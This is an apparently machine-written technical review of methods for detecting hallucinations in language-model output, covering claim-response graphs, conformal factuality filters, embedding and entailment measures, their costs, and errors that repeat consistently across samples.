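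Across three models and five question sets, GRCS correlated negatively with faithfulness in 14 of 15 cases, and in eight it had the strongest negative correlation of all the scores. The method of Da and colleagues reached about −0.25 to −0.30 in its best cases, but its correlation was positive in several others. These figures are plain correlations, so they don't depend on a trained or tuned threshold.

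Revalor and colleagues treat GRCS as an uncertainty score, which should rise as faithfulness falls. But by their formula, GRCS rises when the chains agree, so the result would mean that more agreement goes with less faithful reasoning. They suggest that models sometimes repeat one flawed shortcut, but they also write that this increases the distance between chains, which would lower GRCS. A simpler explanation is that on easy questions the chains probably agree and the model can answer early, so the test counts sound reasoning as unfaithful.

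#### Choosing a chain and then forbidding it

The framework also selects an answer using Graph Self-Consistency, which takes the answer of the most central chain instead of the most common final answer used by ordinary self-consistency. This lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 7.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and by 9.0 points on medical exam questions. Results were mixed for Phi-4. For a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but not significantly.

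Revalor and colleagues argue that the correct answers the graph method lost were lucky guesses. Among questions that only one of the two methods got right, they found sound reasoning behind 79.5% of the graph method's correct answers and 57.6% of the majority vote's. This partly supports their argument, but the graph method also lost some well-reasoned answers. For Llama on the medical questions, 40% of the answers that only the majority vote got right had sound reasoning.

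In the robustness test, the model sees its most central chain and is told not to reuse any of the steps. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, accuracy mostly stayed the same, while faithfulness fell in 43.2% of cases for Llama, 55.0% for Phi-4 and 15.2% for DeepSeek. Revalor and colleagues conclude that much of the model's reasoning depends on the central chain. Forbidding a randomly chosen chain would be a useful comparison, since forbidding any good argument may force a model to use a worse one.

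### A threshold with a guarantee

None of these scores determines how many claims to delete. That can be decided with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns almost any score into a decision with a known error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use it to choose a threshold such that at least a fraction 1 − α of the filtered responses contain no false claim, where the user picks α.

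The method needs n responses with labelled claims, the calibration set. With confidence scores between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration response, find r, the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there is none. Keeping only claims that score above r would remove every error.
2. Sort the n values of r from lowest to highest.
3. Use the value at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
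4. In a new response, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose nine labelled responses have r values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. Since ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, the threshold is the eighth-smallest value, 0.70. A new response with claims scoring 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.30 keeps only the first two.

The guarantee holds because, if the new response is like the other nine, its r is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten values are ranked. The probability that it falls in one of the first eight is 8/10, and in that case every claim above 0.70 is true. In general, with n examples and no two equal values of r, the probability of a fully correct output lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 examples, because with nine the threshold would have to be the tenth value, and there are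 only nine values to choose from.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random. Better scores only help the method keep more true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto mainly used support counts from five samples, breaking ties with GPT-4's stated confidence, but the closeness scores of Jiang and colleagues would also work.

They tested the method on GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier crowdsourced labels. Only about a quarter of the biographies were free of errors before filtering (their introduction gives 30%). Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept roughly half the claims. On Natural Questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct responses by about 15 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, deleting about a tenth had a similar effect.

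An empty response counts as correct, so a response can meet the guarantee without being useful. When GPT-4 listed four people named John Estes, the filter left only the blues musician. The remaining text contains no false claim, but it no longer shows that the name is ambiguous.

### Keeping a claim only with its premises

Mohri and Hashimoto assume that a response is correct exactly when each of its claims is correct. This is reasonable for separate facts, but a proof can consist of true statements and still have a gap. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model computes the slope of a line in two ways and sets the expressions equal. The ordinary filter deletes the second expression but keeps the step that uses it.

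An ordered list of claims is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. One model splits the response into claims, and GPT-4o then draws the dependency graph. A filter removes every claim whose risk, defined as 1 minus the support count, is above a threshold, along with every claim that depends on a removed claim.

Suppose the claim about the firm's founding year has a support count of 0.6, the claim about its fiftieth anniversary has 0.8, and the claim that it makes bicycles has 1. Only the anniversary claim depends on another claim, the one about the founding year.

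| Highest risk allowed | Ordinary filter keeps | Coherent filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bicycles | Bicycles |
| 0.2 | Bicycles, anniversary | Bicycles |
| 0.4 | All three | All three |

Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrate the threshold on the sets of claims that remain after deleting both the claims that fail the threshold and those left unsupported. For each labelled response, they find the lowest risk at which the remaining set is no longer coherently factual, and then apply the same kind of quantile rule. Applying the ordinary threshold first and deleting unsupported claims afterwards also gives coherent text, but it tends to delete more than the chosen error rate requires.

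A variant passes uncertainty backwards along the arrows. It replaces a claim's risk σ(v) with

(1 − β) σ(v) + β × (median risk of the claims that depend on v),

with β = 0.5. The founding year's risk falls from 0.4 to 0.3 because the anniversary has a risk of only 0.2. This helps if the anniversary is real evidence for the year. If the samples share a mistaken date, it makes the mistake look safer.

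#### Results on mathematical problems

On the MATH responses from the earlier study, the coherent filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The ordinary filter missed its target when people judged whole arguments instead of single claims. A simple chain graph, in which each step depends on the one before, kept fewer claims at most error rates, so the branching structure seems to matter. Even at a target of 90%, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

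The filtered text was more useful as a starting point for a second attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave it back to the model with the original problem and asked the model to fill in what was missing. Without this help, the model's error rate was 28%.

| Target error rate of the filter | Error rate after coherent filtering | Error rate after ordinary filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
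| 10% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 15% | 14% | 18.8% |

The guarantee covers the filtered text, not the new answer, which is why the error rate can be 10% when the target is 5%.

The lower bound holds even if the dependency graphs are bad, as long as the labels correctly say which sets of claims are coherent. Labelling every possible set takes a lot of work, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also had annotators judge each claim on the assumption that its ancestors were true, then used the graph to work out the labels for whole sets. Thresholds based on these labels met their targets on MATH when people then judged the whole sets. On FELM, a collection of word problems, the results differed somewhat from the targets. Without human judgements of whole sets, it is unclear whether bad graphs were the cause.

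The graphs for FActScore prompts, which ask for biographies, contained cycles and made no sense. Rubin-Toles and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any directed structure in such text. Errors in a biography can still occur together without one claim being a premise of another. If a model confuses two people with the same name, for instance, it may get the birthplace, school and career all wrong, and a dependency graph doesn't record this connection. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long arguments, where tracking premises would be most useful.

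### What breaks the guarantee

Both filters assume that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Random draws from one fixed pool of questions meet this condition. Real use often doesn't:

- **The questions change.** If the labelled biographies are about famous people and users ask about obscure ones, false claims may score higher than before. If half of the new responses have a false claim above 0.70, the threshold from the example gives 50% fully correct outputs instead of 80%.
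- **The system changes.** A new model version, prompt or claim extractor can shift the scores, so the old threshold no longer applies.
- **Someone selects the cases.** If users send only answers they already distrust through the filter, those answers will probably contain more errors than the calibration set.
- **Someone tunes the score on the calibration set.** The labelled examples then fit the score better than new ones will. Rubin-Toles and colleagues chose β = 0.5 because it performed well, which weakens the formal guarantee for that variant if they used the same problems to choose and to calibrate.

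Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average. A filter that is right on 95% of questions about famous people and 50% of questions about obscure people meets an 80% target if two thirds of the questions are about famous people. Rubin-Toles and colleagues cite later methods that adapt the guarantee to the prompt or to groups of prompts.

The result also varies with the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto split their 50 responses in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of correct outputs had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, though part of this comes from testing on only 25 responses. Users of such a filter should therefore periodically label a fresh sample of its outputs and count how many are fully correct.

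## Accuracy and cost against string and embedding measures

A graph is worth building if it ranks claims much better than measures that need less compute, or if it shows something they can't. Better scores let a filter keep more true claims.

### Four ways to score the same response

Bouchard and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They describe every method by three choices: how it splits the response, how it scores the pieces, and how it combines those scores into one for the whole response. Their scoring methods fall into four families:

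- Unit-response methods check each sentence or claim against the full text of every sample. With claims and entailment probabilities, this is a graded support count.
- Matched-unit methods also split the samples, and compare each unit with the most similar one in every sample.
- Unit-QA methods turn each unit into a question and compare new answers to it, as Farquhar and colleagues do.
- Graph-based methods build a claim-response graph and compute centralities.

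In this scheme, string and embedding measures are ways of comparing matched sentences or answers to questions. Bouchard and colleagues also apply embeddings to whole responses.

Five models (two from Google's Gemini 2.5 series, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick) answered 500 biography prompts from FActScore and 400 prompts from a new dataset, FactScore-STEM-Geo, which asks for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each prompt got one main response and ten samples. The responses averaged 80 to 156 words, so the results may not apply to reports of several pages.

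Gemini-2.5-Flash split the responses into claims and graded the claims against Wikipedia, although it had also written some of the responses. As a check, GPT-4o regraded 400 claims and 400 sentences from each of four models. The two graders agreed on 89–92% of the claims and 82–85% of the sentences, and their agreement on Gemini's own responses was not unusual.

This table shows the claim-level AUROC, averaged over the five models.

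| Score for a claim | Biographies | STEM-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| Support count, using entailment probabilities | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Closeness | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| PageRank | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Questions, answers compared by non-contradiction | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Questions, answers compared by cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Questions, answers compared by exact match | 0.60 | 0.56 |

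The best graph centrality had a higher AUROC than the support count in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but always by less than 0.01. The support count had the higher AUROC in the other three, and it had the highest AUPRC for finding true claims in all ten.

Even the graphs' small lead depends on choosing the centrality measure after seeing the results, and picking one in advance would bring no overall gain. Closeness is about half a point ahead of the support count on biographies but about a point behind it for every model on STEM-Geo. PageRank roughly equals the support count on STEM-Geo but is three points worse on biographies.

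Jiang and colleagues found a clear advantage for closeness. The results may differ because their support count used yes-or-no judgments, which produce many ties. The entailment probabilities used here rarely tie, so closeness adds less. The models and most of the prompts also differ between the two studies, so this explanation needs a direct test.

The question-based scores did worst, and Bouchard and colleagues trace the problem to the small size of the claims. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so varied answers don't indicate an error. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues, who used larger units, got better results. The method of comparing the answers matters much less, since exact match, a pure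 string measure, is within four points of the NLI model.

### Where embeddings keep up

The sentence-level comparison excludes graph-based methods because a sentence usually contains several claims, so there is no clear way to merge the sentences of different samples into one list. The remaining methods can be compared by AUROC, again averaged over the five models.

| Score for a sentence | Biographies | STEM-Geo |
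|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the full samples | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Questions, answers compared by cosine similarity | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Best-matching sentence, BERTScore | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Best-matching sentence, cosine similarity | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Best-matching sentence, entailment | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Checking a sentence against the full samples is the safest choice. When it is compared only with the best-matching sentence, both embedding measures outperform the NLI model on biographies but do worse than it on STEM-Geo. A single sentence from another sample often contains only part of the supporting information, which is a serious problem for an entailment test but less so for a similarity measure.

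All these figures are lower than the best ones for claims. A sentence is correct only if everything in it is correct. In the biographies, 35–53% of the sentences were correct, compared with 65–79% of the claims. The lower agreement between the graders suggests that noisy labels may also explain part of the gap.

For whole responses, Bouchard and colleagues correlate each confidence score with the share of claims that are correct (or the share of sentences, for sentence-level scores). The table shows the average Pearson correlations, where higher is better.

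| Score for a whole response | Biographies | STEM-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| Average closeness of its claims | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Average support count of its claims | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BERTScore between whole responses | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Average over questions about its claims, non-contradiction | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Cosine similarity between whole responses | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average non-contradiction of its claims | 0.47 | 0.43 |
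| Semantic entropy of whole responses | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Non-contradiction between whole responses | 0.36 | 0.36 |

On biographies, BERTScore comes within nine points of the claim-based scores, although it extracts no claims. On STEM-Geo, it has almost no relation to factuality. Closeness and the support count also perform much worse there than on biographies, but the scores based on non-contradiction do not.

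Omissions seem to explain the change in ranking better than the averaging of noisy claim scores, which Bouchard and colleagues suggest may be partly responsible. The question-based scores do best here even though they are the noisiest for single claims. Two responses about a mountain can include different facts and both be right, which lowers entailment and similarity but creates no contradiction. Asking a separate question about each claim also avoids the problem, because every new answer has to address that claim. If this is correct, a measure's success on biographies is weak evidence of how well it will work on open-ended prompts.

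### Embedding the same answers with and without triples

Yuan and colleagues test the extraction step more directly with their method, KG-UQ. The baseline embeds each full response and uses the average distance between the embeddings as the uncertainty. The structured version converts each response into triples, joins them into a simplified paragraph and embeds that instead.

FActScore measured the factuality of biographies written by six models. Uncertainty scores should be higher when factuality is lower, so more negative correlations are better. The last column gives the correlation for lexical similarity, which compares the words of the responses.

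| Model | Pearson, plain text | Pearson, triples | Spearman, plain text | Spearman, triples | Pearson, lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.66 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| GPT-4 | −0.42 | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.24 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.67 | −0.54 | −0.56 | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.55 | −0.26 | −0.80 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.65 | −0.63 | −0.62 | −0.73 | −0.21 |
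| Vicuna-33B | −0.84 | −0.77 | −0.83 | −0.77 | −0.79 |

The triples improve the Pearson correlation only for Llama-3.1-8B and the Spearman correlation for both Llama models. They lower both correlations for the other four models. Plain embeddings beat lexical similarity for all six models, while the triples beat it for only three. Yuan and colleagues conclude that knowledge graphs improve the correlation for both open and closed models, although all three closed models in the table do worse with triples.

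Some of these differences are too small to interpret. FActScore provides 183 names with human labels and 500 without. If the experiment used the 183, a correlation near −0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.06. The difference of 0.02 for Llama-3.1-70B would then be within sampling error, but the difference of 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B would not.

Yuan and colleagues blame the losses on unstable extraction, which is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama models' responses presumably went through the same extractor and their results mostly improved. Perhaps those responses vary more in layout, length or filler, and converting them to triples would remove that variation. Plain embeddings also did unusually badly with Llama-3.1-8B, which left more room for improvement. There is no direct evidence for either idea.

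The experiment is also a limited test of graphs, because it turns the triples into a paragraph and the paragraph into one vector, so the links between entities no longer play a separate role. Yuan and colleagues describe another version that embeds the graph with a graph neural network. A third set of results for their method, apparently from this version, has Pearson correlations between −0.38 and 0.13, worse than plain embeddings for five of the six models. The evidence is therefore against routinely extracting triples before embedding, but it doesn't rule out better ways of comparing graphs.

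Comparisons with the competing methods need caution because some of the scores probably have the wrong sign. The LUQ scores have a correlation of +0.68 for GPT-3.5, but the LUQ paper reported −0.71.

### What a graph costs

Suppose a system samples ten responses of 90 words each. To build a claim-response graph from them, it splits five into claims, merges the five lists and ends up with 25 distinct claims. Checking every claim against every response takes 10 × 25 = 250 entailment judgments. The total is:

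- ten calls to write the responses
- five calls to split them
- four calls to merge the lists
- 250 judgments, by a language model or a smaller NLI model

An embedding measure needs the same ten responses. It encodes each one and then makes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 cosine comparisons, which take almost no time. The embedding model processes about 900 words, while the entailment judge processes a 90-word response 250 times, or 22,500 words, plus the claims.

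In practice, 25 distinct claims is too low. Bouchard and colleagues found 22 to 32 claims in an average main response, and two to three times as many distinct claims after merging the samples. At 75 distinct claims, the estimate rises to 750 judgments and 67,500 words.

The gap in how much text must be processed widens as responses get longer. A response ten times as long has about ten times as many claims, and each judgment requires processing ten times as much text, so the total grows about a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for embeddings.

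The next table applies Bouchard and colleagues' formulas to their experiments, which had about 5 sentences and 25 claims per response. The call counts include the ten samples, if the method uses them, but not the main response. Bouchard and colleagues reported the approximate comparison counts and hours for one model and one dataset on a single NVIDIA T4 GPU.

| Method | Language-model calls per prompt | Comparisons per prompt | Hours of comparison |
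|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences against full samples | 10 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Best-matching sentences | 10 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Claims against full samples | 11 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Claim-response graph | 31 | 750 | 7.5 |
| Questions about each sentence | 65 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Questions about each claim | 176 | 250 | 2.5 |

The formula gives 125 comparisons for the questions about claims, not 250, but the 176 calls matter more. Building the graph takes 31 calls because it involves generating, splitting and merging every sample. The merging steps must also run one after another, which adds delay.

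The comparisons take about a minute per prompt for the graph, 20 seconds for support counts and 4 seconds for sentences. The graph takes about three times as long as support counts, for a difference in AUROC of less than 0.01. Matching claims with claims would have taken even longer, at about 6,250 comparisons per prompt, so Bouchard and colleagues left that method out.

Using fewer samples cuts computation by much more than it reduces accuracy. Support counts with five samples need a fifth as many calls (6) and a sixth as many comparisons (125) as the graph with ten samples.

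### Splitting only some sentences

Another way to save time is to extract claims only where they seem likely to help. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, start with an NLI model that compares each sentence of a response with four other samples and averages the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral. What happens next depends on these averages:

1. If entailment or contradiction has the highest average, the sentence stays whole and gets a score like the one in LUQ.
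2. If neutral has the highest average and the averages for entailment and contradiction differ by more than 0.1, a language model splits the sentence into atomic facts, and each fact gets its own score.
3. If neutral has the highest average and the difference is 0.1 or less, the method treats the sentence as irrelevant and drops it.

Between 40% and 70% of the sentences were mostly neutral, and about 30–50% of those were split. Splitting only these sentences reduced total running time by about 60% compared with LUQ-Atomic, which splits every sentence.

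AGSC was also more accurate. On biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, its Pearson correlation with FActScore was −0.71, compared with −0.57 for LUQ-Atomic and −0.55 for LUQ. On LongFact, the correlations were −0.37, −0.33 and −0.20, respectively. The gains were smaller with Llama3-70B, where the correlation on biographies was −0.34 for AGSC and −0.32 for LUQ.

However, the rule for dropping sentences can discard clear warning signs. Suppose one sample supports a sentence, one contradicts it and two don't mention it. The averages are 0.25 for support, 0.25 for contradiction and 0.5 for neutral, so neutral is highest, the difference is 0 and the rule drops the sentence from the score. It also drops an invented detail that no other sample mentions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a poor NLI model could make the method skip false content, but the rule drops the sentences in these two cases even when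 every label is right.

Dropping sentences without support may still help to rank whole responses, since it removes many harmless omissions. When Luo and colleagues gave these sentences a neutral score of 0.5 instead of dropping them, the correlation on biographies weakened from −0.71 to −0.54. This fits the results on STEM-Geo, where the scores that ignored omissions did best. But a method that ignores sentences without support is unreliable for finding the false sentence in a response.

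AGSC's other component sorts the sentences and facts into overlapping topics. Each topic k has a mass M_k, the sum of the memberships γ_hk of all units h, and an uncertainty U_k. The final score weights each topic by its share of the total mass:

U = Σ_k (M_k / Σ_j M_j) · U_k, where U_k = (1 / M_k) Σ_h γ_hk U(h).

The masses M_k cancel, and each unit's memberships add up to 1, so this equals the plain average of U(h) over all units, and the topics have no effect in the printed formulas. But removing the topics reportedly weakened the correlation on LongFact from −0.37 to −0.20, and replacing them with non-overlapping topics also changed it, so the code must do something that the formulas leave out.

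AGSC's results also don't reliably show how strings or graphs over answers compare with claim-based scores, because the figures for different methods have constant ratios that separate measurements would not produce. In every row of the main results, the figures for lexical similarity, eccentricity and Deg are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 times the figure for LUQ, apart from rounding. The figure for semantic entropy, where available, is 0.75 times the LUQ figure.

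### The information that all these measures share

Graphs, strings and embeddings differ in how they organize the samples, but they all start from the same generated text. Liang and colleagues classify uncertainty methods by where they observe the model. Their survey distinguishes four "lenses":

| Lens | What it observes |
|---|---|
| Structural | What each component of the network adds to the model's internal state |
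| Representational | The internal state itself |
| Distributional | The probabilities of the next token |
| Semantical | The distribution over the meanings of the outputs |

Each observation in the table determines the one below it, and each step can lose information. The semantical lens includes methods that represent meanings as clusters, graphs, manifolds or the model's own reports of its confidence. Embeddings seem to belong with manifolds, which are continuous spaces. A graph may therefore use the information in the samples better than an embedding, but it can't recover information the samples don't contain. The order of the lenses does not determine which method within a lens is best.

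More information, such as token probabilities, is also not always more useful. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a model's answers to a question of opinion all take the same position, but its token probabilities suggest uncertainty because they are spread over many phrasings.

Liang and colleagues treat efficiency separately, as a matter of what a method has to sample and which additional tools it requires. Token probabilities can take very little computation, because one response is enough. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the probability of the response had Pearson correlations of −0.26, −0.38 and −0.54 with factuality for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Vicuna-33B. An entropy estimated from the probabilities of several samples reached −0.50, −0.62 and −0.75 for the same models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a single response did slightly better than plain embeddings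 of several responses.

Results for commercial models are less consistent. Bouchard and colleagues measured the correlation between a length-adjusted probability and factuality on biographies, where a positive correlation is better. They found correlations of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but almost none for the Gemini models.

### Choosing a measure

Discrete semantic entropy is a reasonable default for short answers. Both it and a graph over the answers take little compute, because neither has to extract claims. LGU is worth trying if correct answers often differ in precision, though its gain over semantic entropy ranged from zero to about 7 points of AUROC. Embeddings alone are risky when the answer is a date, number or code.

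A system that decides which long responses need review only has to rank whole responses. For biographies, average support counts work well, and BERTScore is a substitute that takes less compute. For prompts that let the model choose which facts to include, non-contradiction is a better starting point. These results differ so much between two datasets that anyone deploying such a score should first test it on a few hundred labelled responses to their own prompts.

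Locating an error requires scores for individual claims, which justifies the extra computation needed to extract them. The default should be the support count, computed with entailment probabilities and five samples. Bouchard and colleagues found that removing the lowest-scoring half of the claims raised the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%. The ranking is still far from perfect, with an average AUROC of only 0.69 on STEM-Geo.

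Building the rest of the graph makes more sense if the system already combines claims from several responses into a new answer. Such a system needs the merged list and the entailment checks anyway, and calculating closeness from them takes almost no extra computation. Even so, the results on STEM-Geo are a reason to compare closeness with the support count before using it.

By default, the graph tool from CVS Health cuts every response to 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, before passing it to the NLI model. A claim that a sample supports only in its last paragraph could therefore look unsupported, so this limit needs checking when the documents are long.

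Every score also needs its own threshold. Applying the threshold tuned for closeness to support counts lowered F1 from 0.84 to 0.76 for Llama 4's biographies. Bouchard and colleagues report that thresholds for the same score transfer well between their two datasets, with a loss of at most 0.03 for claims, but Llama 4's results on STEM-Geo can't show whether a threshold transfers. Of its claims there, 73% are true, so accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.85, while the scores reached only 0.84 with their own tuned thresholds.

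On a tight budget, the token probabilities of the response are worth trying first, if the model provides them and they are informative. Otherwise, five samples and an embedding model can rank whole responses on a narrow topic. An NLI model can roughly locate errors by checking each sentence against the same five samples. For a five-sentence response, this takes about 25 comparisons and no extraction calls.

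## When the samples agree on something false

Methods that compare samples all rely on the premise that facts a model has learned recur across its samples, while claims it invents vary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, gave an early counterexample to each half of this premise. When they asked ChatGPT whether pi is smaller than 3.2, it gave the same wrong answer every time. On a question about a US senator's education, its temperature-zero answer was correct, but several samples at a higher temperature were wrong.

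### Errors that every sample repeats

If ten biographies give the same wrong birthplace, that claim has a support count of 1 and the highest possible closeness in its graph, so no graph built from the samples can reveal the error.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these mistakes self-consistent errors. A wrong temperature-zero answer counts as one if 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as it. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The low temperature probably raises the counts, since some of these answers might vary at a temperature of 1.

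They then tested how well four kinds of detector separate each type of error from correct answers. The table shows AUROC, averaged over four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.75 | 0.89 |

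The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors are the ones whose samples agree. The classifier's result in the last row is more informative. The classifier doesn't use agreement between samples and was trained on labelled examples from the other dataset, but it still does much worse on self-consistent errors.

The share of errors that repeat across samples depends on which errors are counted. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for about 12% of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers on SQuAD, all ten samples were identical. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a much higher figure for one class of confident errors by instruction-tuned models, over 68% of which persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an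 AUROC of only 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. Answers this confident leave little room for variation, so the figures for them don't describe errors in general.

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes confident errors mainly to false information stored in the model, and recommends retrieving outside documents or editing the model's knowledge. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes training a model to give more varied answers, which should help only if the model has some uncertainty for the extra variety to reveal.

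### True details that few samples mention

The other half of the premise fails when a response includes a true but minor fact that most samples leave out. Whether that fact looks uncertain depends on how a method treats omissions. Suppose a method checks a claim against ten samples:

| What the samples do | Support count | Average non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| All ten support the claim | 1 | 1 |
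| Two support it and eight don't mention it | 0.2 | 1 |
| Two support it and eight contradict it | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The support count can't distinguish a rarely mentioned claim from a disputed one. Non-contradiction can, but it gives a rarely mentioned claim the same score as one that every sample supports. That is risky because an invented detail can also go unmentioned in the other samples. Reporting both numbers would distinguish all three kinds of claim, but it wouldn't show whether a rarely mentioned claim is true or invented.

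In a claim-response graph, a response has no edge to a claim whether it omits the claim or contradicts it, so no centrality measure can distinguish the two cases. FactSelfCheck doesn't distinguish them either. GCA and AGSC partly distinguish them in long answers, and Semantic Density and LGU do in short ones.

### Rephrasing the question

Changing the prompt can expose a repeated error. In the main example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 keeps answering that 3691 is not a prime number, usually on the grounds that it is "divisible by 7 and 13". When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model correctly answers yes.

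The SAC3 method has a language model write ten rewordings of a question and discard any that change its meaning. The model under test answers each rewording once, and the score is the share of these answers that disagree with the original answer. SAC3 compares questions and answers together, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. Another variant puts the original question and the rewordings to a second model, here Guanaco-33b. The table shows AUROC out of 100.

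| Dataset | Same question, ten samples | Ten rewordings | Second model | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 65.9 | 99.4 | – | – |
| US senators | 56.1 | 99.7 | – | – |
| HotpotQA | 74.2 | 81.3 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Natural Questions | 70.5 | 77.2 | 72.7 | 77.2 |

The near-perfect scores in the first two rows come from an unusually easy test. Every number in the first dataset is prime, so "yes" is always correct, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the false answers themselves. A model that said yes to every reworded question would get a perfect score without knowing anything about primes. The senator questions have the same flaw, since the correct answer is always "no". The gains of about 7 points on the other two datasets are a better guide to how much rewording can help.

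Some errors also persist when the prompt is reworded. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that depend on the prompt from persistent ones, and argues that measuring uncertainty can't address the persistent kind, which may require better training data or outside fact-checking. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, but calls an error a confabulation if no tested wording produces a correct answer. This classification depends on which wordings researchers try, since another might produce the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense.

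### Asking a second model

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the other 90%, the Llama model may sometimes have given a different wrong answer or varied between several, but even then a comparison would show disagreement.

The second model must also be able to answer questions on the subject. In Zhang and colleagues' results, using Guanaco as the second model worked better than only rewording the question on HotpotQA, but worse on Natural Questions. On a set of only false answers about senators, the second-model check caught 45.6% with Guanaco and 21.0% with the smaller Falcon-7b. These rates were low because both models often refused to answer.

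Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, argue that existing methods already come close to the best result possible from one model's own samples. They combine disagreement within the first model and disagreement with a second in a weighted average:

(1 − λ) × self-disagreement + λ × cross-model disagreement.

This came close to the oracle they use as an upper limit. Tan and colleagues say that sampling from both models takes 10 to 20 extra responses per question. They instead pass the first model's answer through the second model once and train a classifier on the second model's hidden states. Combining this classifier with the original one raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83. The method requires labelled examples and access to the second model's internals, but it can detect errors that the first model repeats across samples.

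A claim-response graph could include responses from both models, but it would need to measure support separately for each, because pooling would hide disagreement between them. If all ten responses from one model support a claim and none of the ten from the other do, the claim's pooled support is 0.5, the same as for a claim that each model makes half the time.

### Questioning the model about its own claims

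In long answers, one early error can also lead to many later errors that are consistent with it. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, asked Llama-3.3-70B for five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and racing car designer. One response described him as an Irish architect and credited him with a firm, a tower and two awards. All 11 of its claims were false, but three of the five responses supported the claim that he was an architect, giving that claim a support count of 0.6.

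IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification) tests each claim outside the story that produced it:

1. The model splits a response into claims and writes up to three questions about each.
2. It answers every question several times without seeing the response.
3. It estimates how far the answers contradict the claim and all the claims before it. The faithfulness of the claim is 1 minus the average contradiction.
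4. Low faithfulness also counts against later claims, with an effect that fades with distance. The final score combines this penalty with the support count.

When asked directly for Byrne's profession, the model answered architect once and civil engineer twice, so the claim that he "is an Irish architect" got a faithfulness of only 0.17. The judge mistakenly rated "He is an architect" as half contradicting that claim.

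The check is weaker for details that can all be true at once. The response credited Byrne with a President's Award, while the separate answers named two other prizes. A person can win several awards, so the invented award still scored 0.72 for faithfulness. Its support count of 0.2 was a better sign that it was false.

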